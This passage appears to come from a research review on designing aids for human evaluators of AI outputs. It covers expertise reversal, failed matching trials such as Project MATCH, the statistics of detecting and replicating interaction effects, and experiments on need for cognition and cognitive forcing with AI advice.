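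Kalyuga describes a similar split in work by Danielle McNamara and colleagues on science texts. Readers who knew the subject did better on problems and inferences after reading a sparse text, but remembered more from a fully explained one. Evaluators need to both remember what they read and reason about it. A full explanation might give an expert a better grasp of what a document contains but make its problems harder to see.

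McNamara's team thought that sparse texts made knowledgeable readers think harder, whereas Kalyuga attributes the result to redundant explanations overloading them. If overload is the problem, experts only need the option to skip the explanation, but if the problem is a lack of effort, they may need to work out their own answer before seeing it.

Kalyuga's review covers many other comparisons, and the effect does not always go as far as a reversal. Positive numbers below favour the version with more support, in standard deviations:

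| Support | Less experienced learners | More experienced learners |
|---|---|---|
| Narration added to an animated engineering diagram | +1.18 | −0.62 |
| Worked examples instead of exploration, for circuit equations | +0.69 | −0.33 |
| Icons added to the symbols in a gas simulation | +1.60 | −1.39 |
| A labelled simulation instead of a labelled diagram | +0.92 | +0.41 |

In the last row, both groups benefit. The gas simulation is a good example of Cronbach's hall of mirrors. Icons such as a burner for temperature hindered more knowledgeable students only when the lesson dealt with two quantities at a time. When it dealt with temperature, pressure and volume together, the icons helped everyone. Even the more knowledgeable students were not experts on material that hard.

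The experiment closest to AI oversight may be one by Oksa and colleagues (2010), described in the Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications*. They gave people extracts from Shakespeare's plays, either alone or with a modern translation and interpretation of each line. Novices learned better with the notes, but Shakespeare experts learned better without them. An evaluator reading a document that an AI system has annotated line by line is in much the same position, but also has to decide whether the notes are right.

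A meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod (2025) gives the best estimate of the effect's size. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, an article for teachers, reports that the meta-analysis combined 176 effect sizes from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did 0.505 standard deviations better with more support, while those with much prior knowledge did 0.428 standard deviations better with less. If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice given more support would outscore about 69% of novices given less, but the average knowledgeable learner given more support would outscore about 33% of similar learners given less.

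These pooled effects are smaller than the largest ones in Kalyuga's table, but they still show a crossover. The effect was strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities, and few studies covered young children. This is mildly encouraging for oversight because the evaluators are adults, though much of what they check is text. According to the article, prior knowledge and support are both matters of degree. The meta-analysis doesn't give teachers a cutoff for changing methods, so an organisation would have to find its own for each aid.

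### Working memory in the classroom

If guidance works by saving working memory, its effect should depend on how much working memory a person has. Lynn Fuchs and colleagues tested this in a series of randomised trials with American fourth-graders (aged about nine or ten) who were weak at arithmetic. Each year's trial involved roughly 250 children from about 50 classrooms. Tutors taught fractions to small groups three times a week for 12 weeks, and the core programme worked better than ordinary schooling every year. From the second year, the researchers also compared two versions of the programme that differed in only a few minutes of each lesson.

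In the second year, the groups differed in how they spent five minutes of practice. One group did speeded exercises, such as deciding quickly which of two fractions was larger, to make the steps automatic. The other group explained their reasoning about the same topics using physical objects. Neither kind of practice was better on average, but when children had to place fractions on a number line, which kind worked better depended on their working memory. Children at the 10th percentile of working memory did better with explaining, by 0.61 standard deviations, while those at the 90th percentile did better with speeded practice, by 0.52.

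The researchers had designed the speeded practice to compensate for poor working memory, since automatic steps take up less of it. But children needed a certain amount of working memory to benefit from the practice at all. An oversight aid could fail in the same way. For example, a checklist meant to spare people from holding everything in mind won't help someone who loses track of the document while working through the list.

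Two years later, *Supported self‐explaining during fraction intervention* (Fuchs, Malone and colleagues, 2016) reported a trial with 212 children. This time, one group spent seven minutes of each lesson on word problems, and another spent them explaining why one fraction is larger than another. Tutors gave the children good explanations to analyse, discuss and apply, rather than asking them to invent their own. The explaining lessons helped children with weaker working memory more. In the word-problem group, children with poor working memory did worse at comparing fractions than their classmates, while in the explaining group working memory made little difference.

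Both trials suggest that children with poor working memory benefit from explaining, but the second was not a replication of the first. It compared explaining with word problems instead of speeded practice, which the team had by then put into the core programme because it suited the majority. In other research on children with mathematical difficulties, however, those with more working memory were more likely to benefit from training in problem-solving strategies. The difference may lie in how much the training supplies and how much the child has to work out, but nobody has shown this in a single experiment that varies both.

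In *Aptitude-treatment interaction studies in second language acquisition*, Vatz, Tare and colleagues reviewed experiments on whether the best way to teach adults a second language depends on their working memory or skill in analysing language. Most of the studies found significant interactions between aptitude and teaching method. Few, however, used a rigorous matched and mismatched design, in which researchers measure aptitude first, then give some learners the teaching that should suit them and others the teaching that shouldn't. Only this design shows directly how much matching helps. Finding an interaction afterwards does not show that anyone could have used the aptitude scores to place learners better.

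### Learning styles

The most popular matching theory did poorly on such tests. Many teachers believe that some students are visual learners and others verbal or auditory, and that each kind learns best from material in their preferred format. An organisation might apply the same idea to oversight by giving evaluators charts or written explanations, whichever they prefer.

In *Learning Styles: Concepts and Evidence* (2008), Harold Pashler, Mark McDaniel and colleagues set out what would count as evidence for matching teaching to learning styles. Researchers must classify learners by style, randomly assign learners of every style to each teaching method, and then give everyone the same test. The results must show a crossover, meaning that learners with different styles do best with different methods. A result in which pictures help both visual and verbal learners, but help visual learners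 more, is not enough. They found very few studies with a suitable design, and several of those contradicted the theory.

Laura Massa and Richard Mayer (2006) tested whether verbal and visual learners benefit from different kinds of help. In two of their experiments, 52 college students and 61 adults without a college education took a computer lesson on electronics, with help screens that used either words or pictures. The participants also completed 14 measures of whether they were verbal or visual learners, including questionnaires about their preferences and tests of spatial ability. Almost none of the measures predicted who would do better with which kind of help.

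A crossover is the right test of the theory taught to teachers, because that theory is about what works best for each student. Snow might have objected that requiring a crossover is too strict, since an interaction without one can still matter when treatments differ in cost, but the theory isn't about cost.

A more recent meta-analysis by Virginia Clinton-Lisell and Christine Litzinger (2024) combined 21 studies with 1,712 participants and found that matched teaching was better on average, by 0.31 standard deviations. Yet only 26% of the outcome measures showed a benefit of matching for at least two styles. An average benefit can arise without a crossover. For example, if pictures help visual learners by 0.6 standard deviations and make no difference to verbal learners, matching will show an average benefit of 0.3, but giving everyone pictures would work just as well. Clinton-Lisell and Litzinger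 also judged many of the studies to be of low quality and advised against adopting matching widely.

### Project MATCH

The largest test of matching was in psychotherapy. In the 1980s, many clinicians thought that treatments for alcohol problems looked equally good on average because each suited different patients. Small studies had reported many interactions that seemed to confirm this. The US government's alcohol research institute then funded Project MATCH, which published its main results in 1997.

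The project treated 1,726 people in two parallel trials, one with 952 outpatients and the other with 774 people who had just left hospital or intensive day treatment. In each trial, researchers randomly assigned people to one of three 12-week individual therapies. Cognitive behavioural therapy taught skills for avoiding and coping with situations that lead to drinking. Twelve-step facilitation encouraged people to join Alcoholics Anonymous and follow its programme. Motivational enhancement therapy, which had four sessions instead of twelve, tried to strengthen people's own reasons to change.

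Before analysing the results, the researchers wrote down which patients they expected to do better in which therapy. Their main predictions covered 16 comparisons between therapies and ten patient traits, including motivation, severity of psychiatric symptoms and how much a person's friends supported drinking. They then recorded how often and how heavily people drank during the year after treatment.

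People in all three therapies drank much less than before, and the therapies differed little on average. Only one of the ten traits clearly affected which therapy worked better. Outpatients with few psychiatric symptoms had more abstinent days after twelve-step facilitation than after cognitive behavioural therapy, while for those with more symptoms neither was clearly better. Two other traits had effects at only some points during the year.

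Several traits predicted how much patients would drink. Those with more motivation and less support for drinking among their friends tended to do better, but these traits did not help in choosing a therapy. Cronbach had warned in 1957 that valid predictors could have this limitation.

At a three-year follow-up of the outpatients, the match for psychiatric symptoms had disappeared, but one of the project's secondary predictions, about anger, still held. Among the angriest third of patients, those who had received motivational therapy were abstinent on 76.4% of days, compared with about 66% for those in the other two therapies. The pattern reversed among patients low in anger, who did better in the other two. There was also a new match: people whose friends encouraged drinking did better after twelve-step facilitation than after motivational therapy. However, the project tested so many predictions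 that a few were likely to succeed by chance.

The three therapies may have been too alike. All of them gave people regular private conversations with a trained therapist who wanted them to stop drinking, and if those conversations were what helped, no trait could have predicted which therapy would suit a person best. Research on expertise reversal, by contrast, compares treatments that differ sharply in how much knowledge they supply, and measures how much of that knowledge people already have. If this explanation is right, matching aids to evaluators is more likely to be useful when the choice is between a prediction alone and a research guide than when it is between two styles of explanation.

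Researchers tried again with the UK Alcohol Treatment Trial, which randomly assigned 742 people to motivational therapy or to a therapy that built social support for giving up drinking. In 2008 they tested five matching hypotheses and found no support for any of them on any measure, three months or a year after people entered the trial.

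## Why these interactions are hard to detect and replicate

The researchers on the UK Alcohol Treatment Trial found no support for their matching hypotheses. The traits they measured may have made no difference to which therapy suited a person, or 742 people may have been too few to show a difference. If half the patients had a trait that changed the therapy's effect by 0.2 standard deviations, a trial of that size would have detected this only about 28% of the time. The interactions that researchers do report from small trials are often exaggerated or false.

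### How many people an interaction needs

The statistician Andrew Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, works through the arithmetic. Take a trial with N people, half of them novices and half experts, in which a random half of each group gets the aid. The main effect compares two sets of N/2 people, those with the aid and those without. The interaction compares the novices' gain with the experts' gain, so it depends on four averages, each from only N/4 people. If σ is the standard deviation of accuracy within each group, the standard errors (how far chance typically throws an estimate off) are:

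- main effect: √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- interaction: √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction's standard error is twice as large as the main effect's. Power is the chance that a study will get a statistically significant result when the effect is real. For 80% power, the usual target, the true effect must be 2.8 times its standard error.

Suppose an aid raises accuracy by 0.5 standard deviations for novices and 0.3 for experts. The main effect is 0.4 and the interaction is 0.2. Setting σ to 1:

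- main effect: 0.4 = 2.8 × 2/√N, so N = 196
- interaction: 0.2 = 2.8 × 4/√N, so N = 3,136

The interaction is half as large and its standard error is twice as large, so it needs 4² = 16 times as many people. Gelman offers the half-sized interaction as a reasonable default for an aid that helps everyone to a fairly similar degree. Other patterns give very different answers:

| Novices' gain | Experts' gain | Main effect | Interaction | People needed for main effect | People needed for interaction |
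|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 196 | 3,136 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 196 | 784 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 196 | 196 |
| 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 12,544 | 155 |

The last row is close to the average result in the meta-analysis of expertise reversal. A crossover that large is easy to detect, which may be why teaching experiments with about 100 people each kept finding it. Schweizer and Köppel (*In Search of the Lost Interaction*, 2025) object to the rule that interactions always need huge samples, because it assumes that interactions are small and don't cross over.

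After a trial shows that a tool helps one group, testing whether it helps another group less usually requires a much larger sample. Suppose a trial with 196 novices shows that a critique raises accuracy by 0.4 standard deviations. If the critique does nothing for experts, the interaction is also 0.4, and a trial to detect it needs 784 people, four times as many. If experts gain half as much as novices, the trial needs 3,136. Sommet and colleagues (2023), in *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, made similar calculations from the typical effect size in psychology. As Schweizer and Köppel report them, the required samples are 256 people when the effect reverses in the second group, 1,024 when it disappears and 5,575 when it shrinks. Most of the psychological studies that Sommet and colleagues checked had samples that were too small.

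If the team goes ahead with 196 people and the true interaction is 0.2, it has about a 10% chance of a significant result. Gelman warns that even this small chance of success has little value. The standard error is 0.29, so an estimate must reach 0.56 to be significant, and significant estimates average about 0.69, more than three times the true value. A second team that believed the 0.69 estimate would calculate that 267 people gave it 80% power to replicate the result, but its real chance would be about 13%. If the replication failed, people might conclude that the interaction didn't exist.

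Small studies can also seem to show an interaction when researchers haven't tested for one. Suppose novices gain 10 percentage points from an aid and experts gain 6, each with a standard error of 4. The novices' gain is statistically significant and the experts' isn't, but this doesn't show that the aid helps only novices. The two gains differ by 4 points, with a standard error of 5.7, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

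Measuring everyone both with and without the aid reduces the number of people needed, because lasting differences between people cancel out. If scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, the sample needed to detect an interaction of 0.2 falls from 3,136 to 784. Asking each person more questions also helps, because it makes each score less noisy.

### Noisy measures and narrow samples

These calculations assume that researchers correctly identify every novice and expert. If they mislabel 20% of each group, the people labelled novices gain 0.46 on average instead of 0.5, and those labelled experts gain 0.34 instead of 0.3. The measured interaction shrinks from 0.2 to 0.12, and the sample needed for 80% power grows from 3,136 to about 8,700. Classifying people by job title can cause this kind of error, because it labels a landlord who has evicted tenants ten times a novice.

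For traits with a continuous score, such as need for cognition, the equivalent quantity is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. The required sample size is roughly inversely proportional to reliability, so a study using a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.67 needs about 1.5 times as many people as one using a perfectly reliable questionnaire. Evaluators who ignore the aid also make the interaction harder to detect. If half of the novices and half of the experts never open the explanation, the average gain in each group halves, which halves the interaction, and the trial then needs four times as many people.

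The effect of a trait is also hard to detect when the trait barely varies in the sample. A trial of legal explanations might recruit only online workers, whose knowledge of law varies half as much as it does among everyone who might do the job. That trial would need four times as many people to detect the same relationship. Researchers who study teaching often narrow their samples deliberately. Preacher and Sterba note that six of the seven trials they discuss restricted the range of pupils in some way, mostly by choosing those with low scores. This makes sense if the aim is to help struggling pupils, but researchers then have more difficulty finding out which pupils a programme helps most.

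Researchers often discard some of the variation they have by splitting people at the median into "high" and "low" groups. Someone at the 49th percentile then counts the same as someone at the 1st, but differently from someone at the 51st. When a trait follows a bell curve and its effect is linear, a median split loses as much information as discarding 36% of the participants. Grouping people also lets researchers choose where to cut, and a result that isn't significant with a median split may become significant with a split into thirds.

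### Regression to the mean

Some problems persist even in larger samples. Suppose that every evaluator has the same true accuracy of 70% and answers 20 questions without an aid. By chance alone, their scores will vary with a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3/20), or about 10 percentage points. The lower-scoring half will average about 62% and the higher-scoring half about 78%.

Everyone then answers 20 new questions with an aid that does nothing. Good and bad luck don't carry over, so both halves average 70%. The low scorers appear to have gained 8 points and the high scorers to have lost 8. This looks like a crossover interaction in which the aid helps weak evaluators and hinders strong ones, even though the aid has no effect and the evaluators are all equally skilled.

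This is regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually low or high scores to be followed by more ordinary ones. Recruiting thousands of people would only make the false pattern look more certain. Asking each person more questions shrinks it, but slowly. With 100 questions each, the low scorers would still appear to gain almost 4 points. When evaluators really do differ in ability, the false pattern is weaker but mixes with any true one, and researchers can't separate the two using only the data from two rounds.

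A randomised control group solves the problem. If half of the evaluators answer the second set of questions without the aid, their low scorers will also appear to gain 8 points, and subtracting one group's gain from the other's leaves zero. When everyone uses the aid, researchers can use split sampling, which needs a third set of questions. They sort people by their scores on set A, then calculate each person's gain by comparing their scores on sets B and C.

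| | Set A, without the aid | Set B, without the aid | Set C, with the aid | C − A | C − B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower half on set A | 62% | 70% | 70% | +8 | 0 |
| Upper half on set A | 78% | 70% | 70% | −8 | 0 |

The bad luck that put someone in the lower half on set A doesn't affect their scores on sets B and C, so it can't create a gain between those two sets. The researchers should divide the questions at random, because if set C happened to be easier, the aid would seem to help everyone.

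However, split sampling will understate a real interaction if set A is short, because a short set still mislabels people. This is usually better than reporting a false interaction, and regression to the mean has already produced a false association in data on radiologists working with and without AI. Researchers can recover some of the precision lost by splitting the data if they repeat the calculation with the sets in different roles and average the results.

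Measuring people only twice can also mislead. Preacher and Sterba repeat Smith and Sechrest's warning that some apparent interactions may be differences in speed. If experts learn to use debate transcripts in an hour and novices need a week, an afternoon-long trial will show experts gaining more, even if both groups would eventually gain equally. Preacher and Sterba recommend at least three measurements per person, and preferably more.

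### Percentage points or odds

How researchers express accuracy can affect whether they find an interaction and which direction it takes. Suppose an aid raises novices' accuracy from 60% to 70% and experts' from 80% to 88%. Novices seem to benefit more in percentage points, gaining 10 to the experts' 8. But experts seem to benefit more in the share of errors removed, which is two fifths for experts (from 20% to 12%) and a quarter for novices (from 40% to 30%).

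Many statistical models of right and wrong answers use log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. On that scale:

- novices gain ln(0.70/0.30) − ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.44
- experts gain ln(0.88/0.12) − ln(0.80/0.20) = 0.61

So the same four numbers show compensation when measured in percentage points and capitalisation when measured in log-odds. Two papers could correctly report opposite interactions from identical data.

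Percentage points are usually the right choice for deciding who should get an aid. If each group checks 1,000 documents, the aid prevents 100 errors by novices and 80 by experts, so an organisation that can afford it for only one group should give it to the novices. Log-odds are more natural for asking whether the aid works the same way on novices and experts, because they allow for how little room someone at 95% has to improve. An aid that multiplies everyone's odds of being right by the same factor, enough to take a novice from 60% to 70%, would take others from 80% to 86% and from 95% to only 97%. This looks like compensation in percentage points, though all three improved equally in log-odds.

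Preacher and Sterba think that linear relationships are the exception in such data. Gains may peak in the middle of the ability range, as in the debate example, where the judge with intermediate knowledge gained the most. A narrow sample can then reverse the apparent direction of an interaction as well as hide it. A researcher who sampled only the bottom and middle of the range would see gains rise with ability, while one who sampled only the middle and top would see them fall.

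A crossover in the two groups' accuracy does not depend on the scale used. If novices gain and experts lose in percentage points, they also do so in log-odds or any other measure that rises with accuracy. This is another reason to treat a crossover as stronger grounds for matching than a difference in the size of two gains.

### Testing many traits

A trial has one main effect, but researchers can test a separate interaction for each trait they measure. Suppose a team measures expertise, domain knowledge, working memory, need for cognition and calibration, and tests each with four aids. If no trait changes the effect of any aid and the 20 tests are independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The team could correct for this by dividing the threshold by 20, but it would then need almost 6,000 people to detect an interaction of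 0.2 with 80% power.

Researchers are most tempted to search for interactions when an aid has failed on average. Gelman describes interactions as an "escape valve" in weak research, because a team that finds no main effect can keep looking until it finds a group that shows one. One of Gelman's examples is a claim that the size of men's arms is linked to their political views in a way that depends on their parents' socioeconomic status.

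Schweizer and Köppel recommend thinking about the positive predictive value, the probability that a significant result is true. This probability depends on power and on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand. Suppose researchers test 1,000 interactions, of which 100 are real. With 10% power, they will detect 10 of the real ones, and at the 5% threshold they will also get 45 false positives from the other 900. Only 10 of the 55 significant results, or 18%, are true. With 80% power, 80 out of 125, or 64%, are true. A hypothesis with good theory and earlier evidence behind it, such as expertise reversal, starts with much better odds than one thought of after looking at the data.

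Claims that a trait makes no difference need evidence too. Preacher and Sterba complain that researchers often choose a sample size to detect the main effect, test interactions afterwards, and then take a non-significant result to mean that a programme worked equally well for everyone. They suggest equivalence testing instead, in which researchers decide in advance what range of interaction sizes would be too small to matter in practice. They then claim that the trait makes no practical difference only if the whole confidence interval lies within that range. If the range is 0.1 standard deviations either side of zero, this takes more than 6,100 people in the simple design above, even when the estimate is exactly zero.

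### The replication record

Some interactions disappear when the original data are reanalyzed. Preacher and Sterba recount a 1941 study by G. Lester Anderson in which drill seemed to work best for pupils with high aptitude in arithmetic, while teaching that stressed meaning worked best for those with low aptitude. In 1975 Cronbach and Noreen Webb reanalyzed the data, separating each pupil's aptitude relative to the class from the class's average aptitude. The interaction was no longer significant within classes, and there were too few classes to tell whether it held between them. A trial that gives an oversight aid to whole teams could have the same problem, since 200 evaluators in ten teams may provide little more evidence than ten evaluators would.

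In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. Almost all of the original results had been significant, but only 36% of the replications were, and effects in the replications were about half as large on average. Only 8 of 37 interactions (22%) replicated, compared with just under half of the main effects and other simple comparisons.

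In *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments*, Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues (2019) combined this project with three others and trained statistical models to predict which results would replicate. Of 41 interactions, 8 replicated, compared with 48 of the 90 other effects. Whether a result was an interaction was one of the best predictors, after the original p-value and effect size. To explain this, Altmejd and colleagues suggested that interactions involve measurement error in more than one variable, that researchers may look for them when they don't find a main effect, and that the original studies may have had too little power.

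Schweizer and Köppel find the third explanation the most convincing, and it fits the calculation in which a true interaction had a 13% chance of replicating. But the comparison between interactions and main effects is not controlled. In the 2015 project, only about a quarter of social psychology results replicated, compared with about half in cognitive psychology, so some of the gap might reflect the fields the interactions came from.

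### Need for cognition and the strength of arguments

One of the interactions that failed to replicate is especially relevant to oversight. In 1983 John Cacioppo, Richard Petty and Katherine Morris gave students either strong or weak arguments for introducing comprehensive exams at their university. The students had scored in the top or bottom third on need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking. Both groups found the strong arguments more convincing, but the difference was larger in the top group. This supported Cacioppo and Petty's elaboration likelihood model of persuasion, in which the quality of an argument matters most to people who are willing and able to think it through.

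The original 1983 study had just over 110 students. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated it with 2,365 people at 20 sites. Strong arguments again did better than weak ones, but the interaction with need for cognition was not significant (p = 0.72). That interaction explained 17% of the variation in ratings left over from other effects in the original study, but only 0.005% in the replication, where the upper limit of the confidence interval was 0.2%. The project also tested two other interactions, one of them with self-esteem, each on more than 3,100 people. It found neither, although it did find the main effects in the same experiments.

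The replication measured need for cognition with six questions instead of the original 34 so that ten experiments would fit into half an hour, and the scale's reliability fell from 0.87 to 0.67. The main effect of argument quality was also much smaller, accounting for 3.3% of the remaining variation compared with 59% in 1983. If people hardly notice that one argument is better than another, need for cognition has little effect to amplify.

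Neither the lower reliability nor the smaller main effect seems enough to explain the result. The lower reliability alone would have reduced the interaction from 17% to about 14%. If the interaction had also shrunk in proportion to the main effect, it would have been about 0.4%, still above the confidence interval. Ebersole and colleagues add that the sites where argument strength mattered more showed, if anything, weaker interactions. But this reasoning assumes the effect shrinks smoothly. It could instead disappear altogether when tired participants skim the arguments in the middle of a long session.

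Petty and Cacioppo replied in 2016 that the team's choice of methods had predictable consequences. In *Holding replication studies to mainstream standards of evidence*, Wegener and Fabrigar (2018) argue more generally that we learn little from a replication if its result has several possible explanations, for instance because a questionnaire or a set of materials no longer measures what it used to. They want replicators to test the competing explanations, as researchers reporting new findings often have to.

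Andrew Luttrell, Petty and Mengran Xu did such a test in 2017, comparing the Many Labs 3 procedure with a revised one that addressed some of the criticisms. They found the interaction only with the revised procedure. *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat* (Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues, 2017) repeated the comparison at nine sites with 1,219 people. The interaction appeared with the revised procedure (p < 0.001), so the 1983 finding was probably not a fluke, but it had only roughly an eighth of its original strength.

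The revised procedure did not work significantly better than the old one (p = 0.135). That test compared the size of an interaction under the two procedures, which doubles the standard error again. With 1,219 people divided equally, it would have had 80% power only if the old procedure eliminated the effect. The dispute over why Many Labs 3 failed is therefore still open, but both sides now have reason to prefer the revised procedure, which Ebersole and colleagues recommend using with large samples.

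Researchers who study AI explanations have borrowed the same idea. An explanation is an argument for accepting an AI system's answer, and a good evaluator should find sound explanations more convincing than unsound ones. If need for cognition increases that difference, it should help to predict who will catch a bad answer that comes with a plausible explanation. Yet with materials designed to bring out this effect, the best estimate of its size implies that a study needs about 315 people for 80% power, and that a study of 100 people would detect it only about a third of the time. Experiments with AI aids also have to show a difference in accuracy, not just in how convincing people find an argument.

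## Experiments on thinking style and working memory

Researchers who study how people differ in their use of AI advice have mostly measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys thinking. If people who score high read explanations more carefully, they should gain more from them, as the capitalisation theory predicts. The typical experiment recruits lay people online and has each make five to 24 small decisions, with AI advice that is sometimes wrong.

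### Making people think before they accept advice

By 2021, several experiments had found that people given explanations of an AI system's advice still followed it when it was wrong, in some cases more often than people without explanations. Explanations had been expected to reduce this overreliance. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suggested that people rarely weigh each explanation on its merits and instead act on a general impression of how good the AI system is. They also suggested that the mere presence of explanations makes the system look competent.

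Their remedy, cognitive forcing, came from medicine. It interrupts a quick judgment at the moment of decision and makes the person reason. A doctor might have to work through a checklist, pause before settling on a diagnosis or explicitly rule out an alternative. Buçinca and her co-authors tried three versions for AI advice:

- **On demand:** the advice and its explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
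- **Update:** participants answered alone, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image, and the advice appeared after 30 seconds.

They compared these with two ordinary designs that showed the advice and explanation immediately, one of which also displayed the AI's confidence when the AI was unsure. A sixth condition had no AI.

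For each photograph of a meal, participants had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. The "AI" was a simulation that identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. When it was wrong, it overlooked that ingredient and proposed replacing another. The analysis covered 199 US adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worked under two conditions and answered four questions from the need for cognition scale.

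The share of answers that named the right ingredient to remove was:

| | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, people without any help found the ingredient about half the time, and people with ordinary explanations almost never did. Forcing recovered a little under half of that loss but did not raise accuracy overall. Since the AI was right on three quarters of the questions, these averages imply that forcing lowered accuracy on those from roughly 72% to 67%. It seems to have led people to reject some good advice as well as bad.

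Buçinca and colleagues then split the participants at the median need for cognition score and analysed each half separately. On the questions where the AI was wrong, the results were:

| | Lower half, ordinary | Lower half, forcing | Upper half, ordinary | Upper half, forcing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient | 9% | 26% | 8% | 29% |
| Also chose the best replacement | 3% | 6% | 2% | 11% |
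| Followed the AI to the wrong ingredient | 50% | 37% | 77% | 57% |

Forcing significantly helped both halves find the right ingredient. The improvements in the other two rows were significant only in the upper half. The paper concludes that forcing mostly benefits people who already enjoy thinking, and warns that it could widen the gap between them and everyone else.

That conclusion is stronger than the evidence, because the paper reports no test of the difference between the halves. The published standard errors allow a rough check, if the averages are treated as independent. In the second row, the upper half gained 9 points and the lower half 3, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. In the other two rows, the difference was less than one standard error. Need for cognition may well have changed the effect of forcing, but chance could easily have produced these differences.

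The last row of the table also shows a problem with overreliance as a measure. With ordinary explanations, the two halves found the right ingredient equally rarely, but people in the upper half followed the AI to the wrong ingredient much more often, while people in the lower half more often picked some other wrong ingredient (38% of the time, against 16%). Judged by overreliance alone, the upper half would look like worse evaluators. Because people can avoid overreliance by making a different mistake, a low rate of it is weak evidence of a good evaluator unless accuracy is reported too.

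People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs less than the ordinary ones, while the others had no clear preference. Across all participants, those who trusted and liked a design more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. An organisation that let its evaluators choose their favourite aid might therefore get one that helps them catch few errors.

Sander de Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations, which leave out some of the AI's reasons so that users have to work them out. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) list this among the approaches that have reduced overreliance, which is consistent with the average effect of forcing in the meal experiment. But a drop in average overreliance doesn't show who benefited, because people who dislike thinking could have improved as much as people who enjoy it.

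### Later tests of need for cognition

In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Federico Maria Cau and Lucio Davide Spano tested harder decisions and used real machine-learning models instead of a simulation. They asked 288 people to decide whether to approve loans, based on eleven facts about each applicant, such as income and credit history. Participants practised on eight applications with feedback, then judged eight more without it. Some had no AI help, some saw the model's prediction, confidence and test accuracy, and others also saw one of four kinds of explanation. The advice appeared immediately, with no cognitive forcing. It was right on five of the eight applications, although participants read that the model's accuracy was 83%.

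People above and below the median on need for cognition did not differ significantly in accuracy (p = 0.78) or in how difficult they found the task (p = 0.47). The accuracy estimate is fairly precise. If people in the lower half were right 60% of the time, the confidence interval for the upper half would run from about 56% to 65%. Using the original scores instead of a median split gave the same result.

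The study tested whether the trait was associated with performance, so it doesn't show whether people who enjoy thinking gained more from the AI than others did. The researchers could have tested that by using the group without AI as a comparison, but the 288 participants were spread over six conditions. That group therefore had only about 48 people, or 24 in each half if split by the trait, which is enough to detect only a very large interaction.

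People high in need for cognition did much better in the meal experiment (44% of their answers were fully correct, against 23%), but not in the loan experiment. Cau and Spano suspect that loans were too complex and unfamiliar for the trait to matter. This is plausible, because a willingness to think helps only when thinking can reveal the error. However, they proposed it after seeing the results, and the experiments differed in many ways besides difficulty, including that one used pictures of food and the other used tables of financial data.

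Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), whose study Cau and Spano review, tested the interaction directly. They had people solve mazes with an AI system, with or without explanations, and examined whether need for cognition changed the effect of explanations on overreliance when the mazes were hard. They found no evidence that it did, and they too thought the task might have been too hard to reveal a difference.

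Results that favour people high in need for cognition tend to concern outcomes other than accuracy in judging. In another study of decisions about food, Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina (2022) gave people an explanation without a recommendation before they chose. People high in need for cognition learned more from this. In an experiment on music recommendations by Martijn Millecamp and colleagues (2019), explanations made people low in need for cognition more confident about their playlists and people high in it less confident. This crossover in confidence did not recur in the team's 2020 follow-up, perhaps because users of the first system had to open the explanations themselves, whereas the second always displayed them.

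### A crossover from 133 decisions

*The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025) gives the clearest report of an interaction. It compares two kinds of explanation. A local explanation shows how much each fact about an applicant contributed to the AI's verdict. A model-centric explanation describes how the AI decides in general, for instance through a rule. Cau and Spano reanalysed data from 146 participants in the loan experiment and 96 in an experiment on choosing job candidates.

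They predicted that need for cognition would matter when the AI was wrong and displayed low confidence. In the 133 such decisions, the interaction between need for cognition and explanation type was significant (p = 0.041). People low in need for cognition copied the wrong advice less often with local explanations than with model-centric ones, while people high in it copied the advice more often. The paper suggests that detailed explanations persuaded the analytical users. If so, people who enjoy thinking were more easily misled by a plausible explanation of a wrong answer, the opposite of what capitalisation predicts.

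The size of the effect is very uncertain. The interaction is a ratio of odds, estimated at 5.2, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 25. The paper's percentages are also inconsistent. According to the text, local explanations reduced copying from about 28% to 11% among people low in need for cognition and raised it from 17% to 24% among the others. The regression coefficients imply a fall from 81% to 62% and a rise from 67% to 80%. The two sets of figures agree only on direction. The estimate is probably also too large, because it is based on so few decisions. Everyone in the analysis had an explanation of one kind or the other, so the crossover can inform which kind to give but not whether either is better than none.

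The job-candidate data came from *The Influence of Curiosity Traits and On-Demand Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cau and Spano, 2025). Participants had to request assistance, which is a form of cognitive forcing. Accuracy and overreliance did not differ significantly between people low and high in need for cognition, although the meal experiment had suggested that forcing brings out the effect of this trait. They also did not differ significantly between people low and high on two measures of curiosity, or among the four kinds of explanation.

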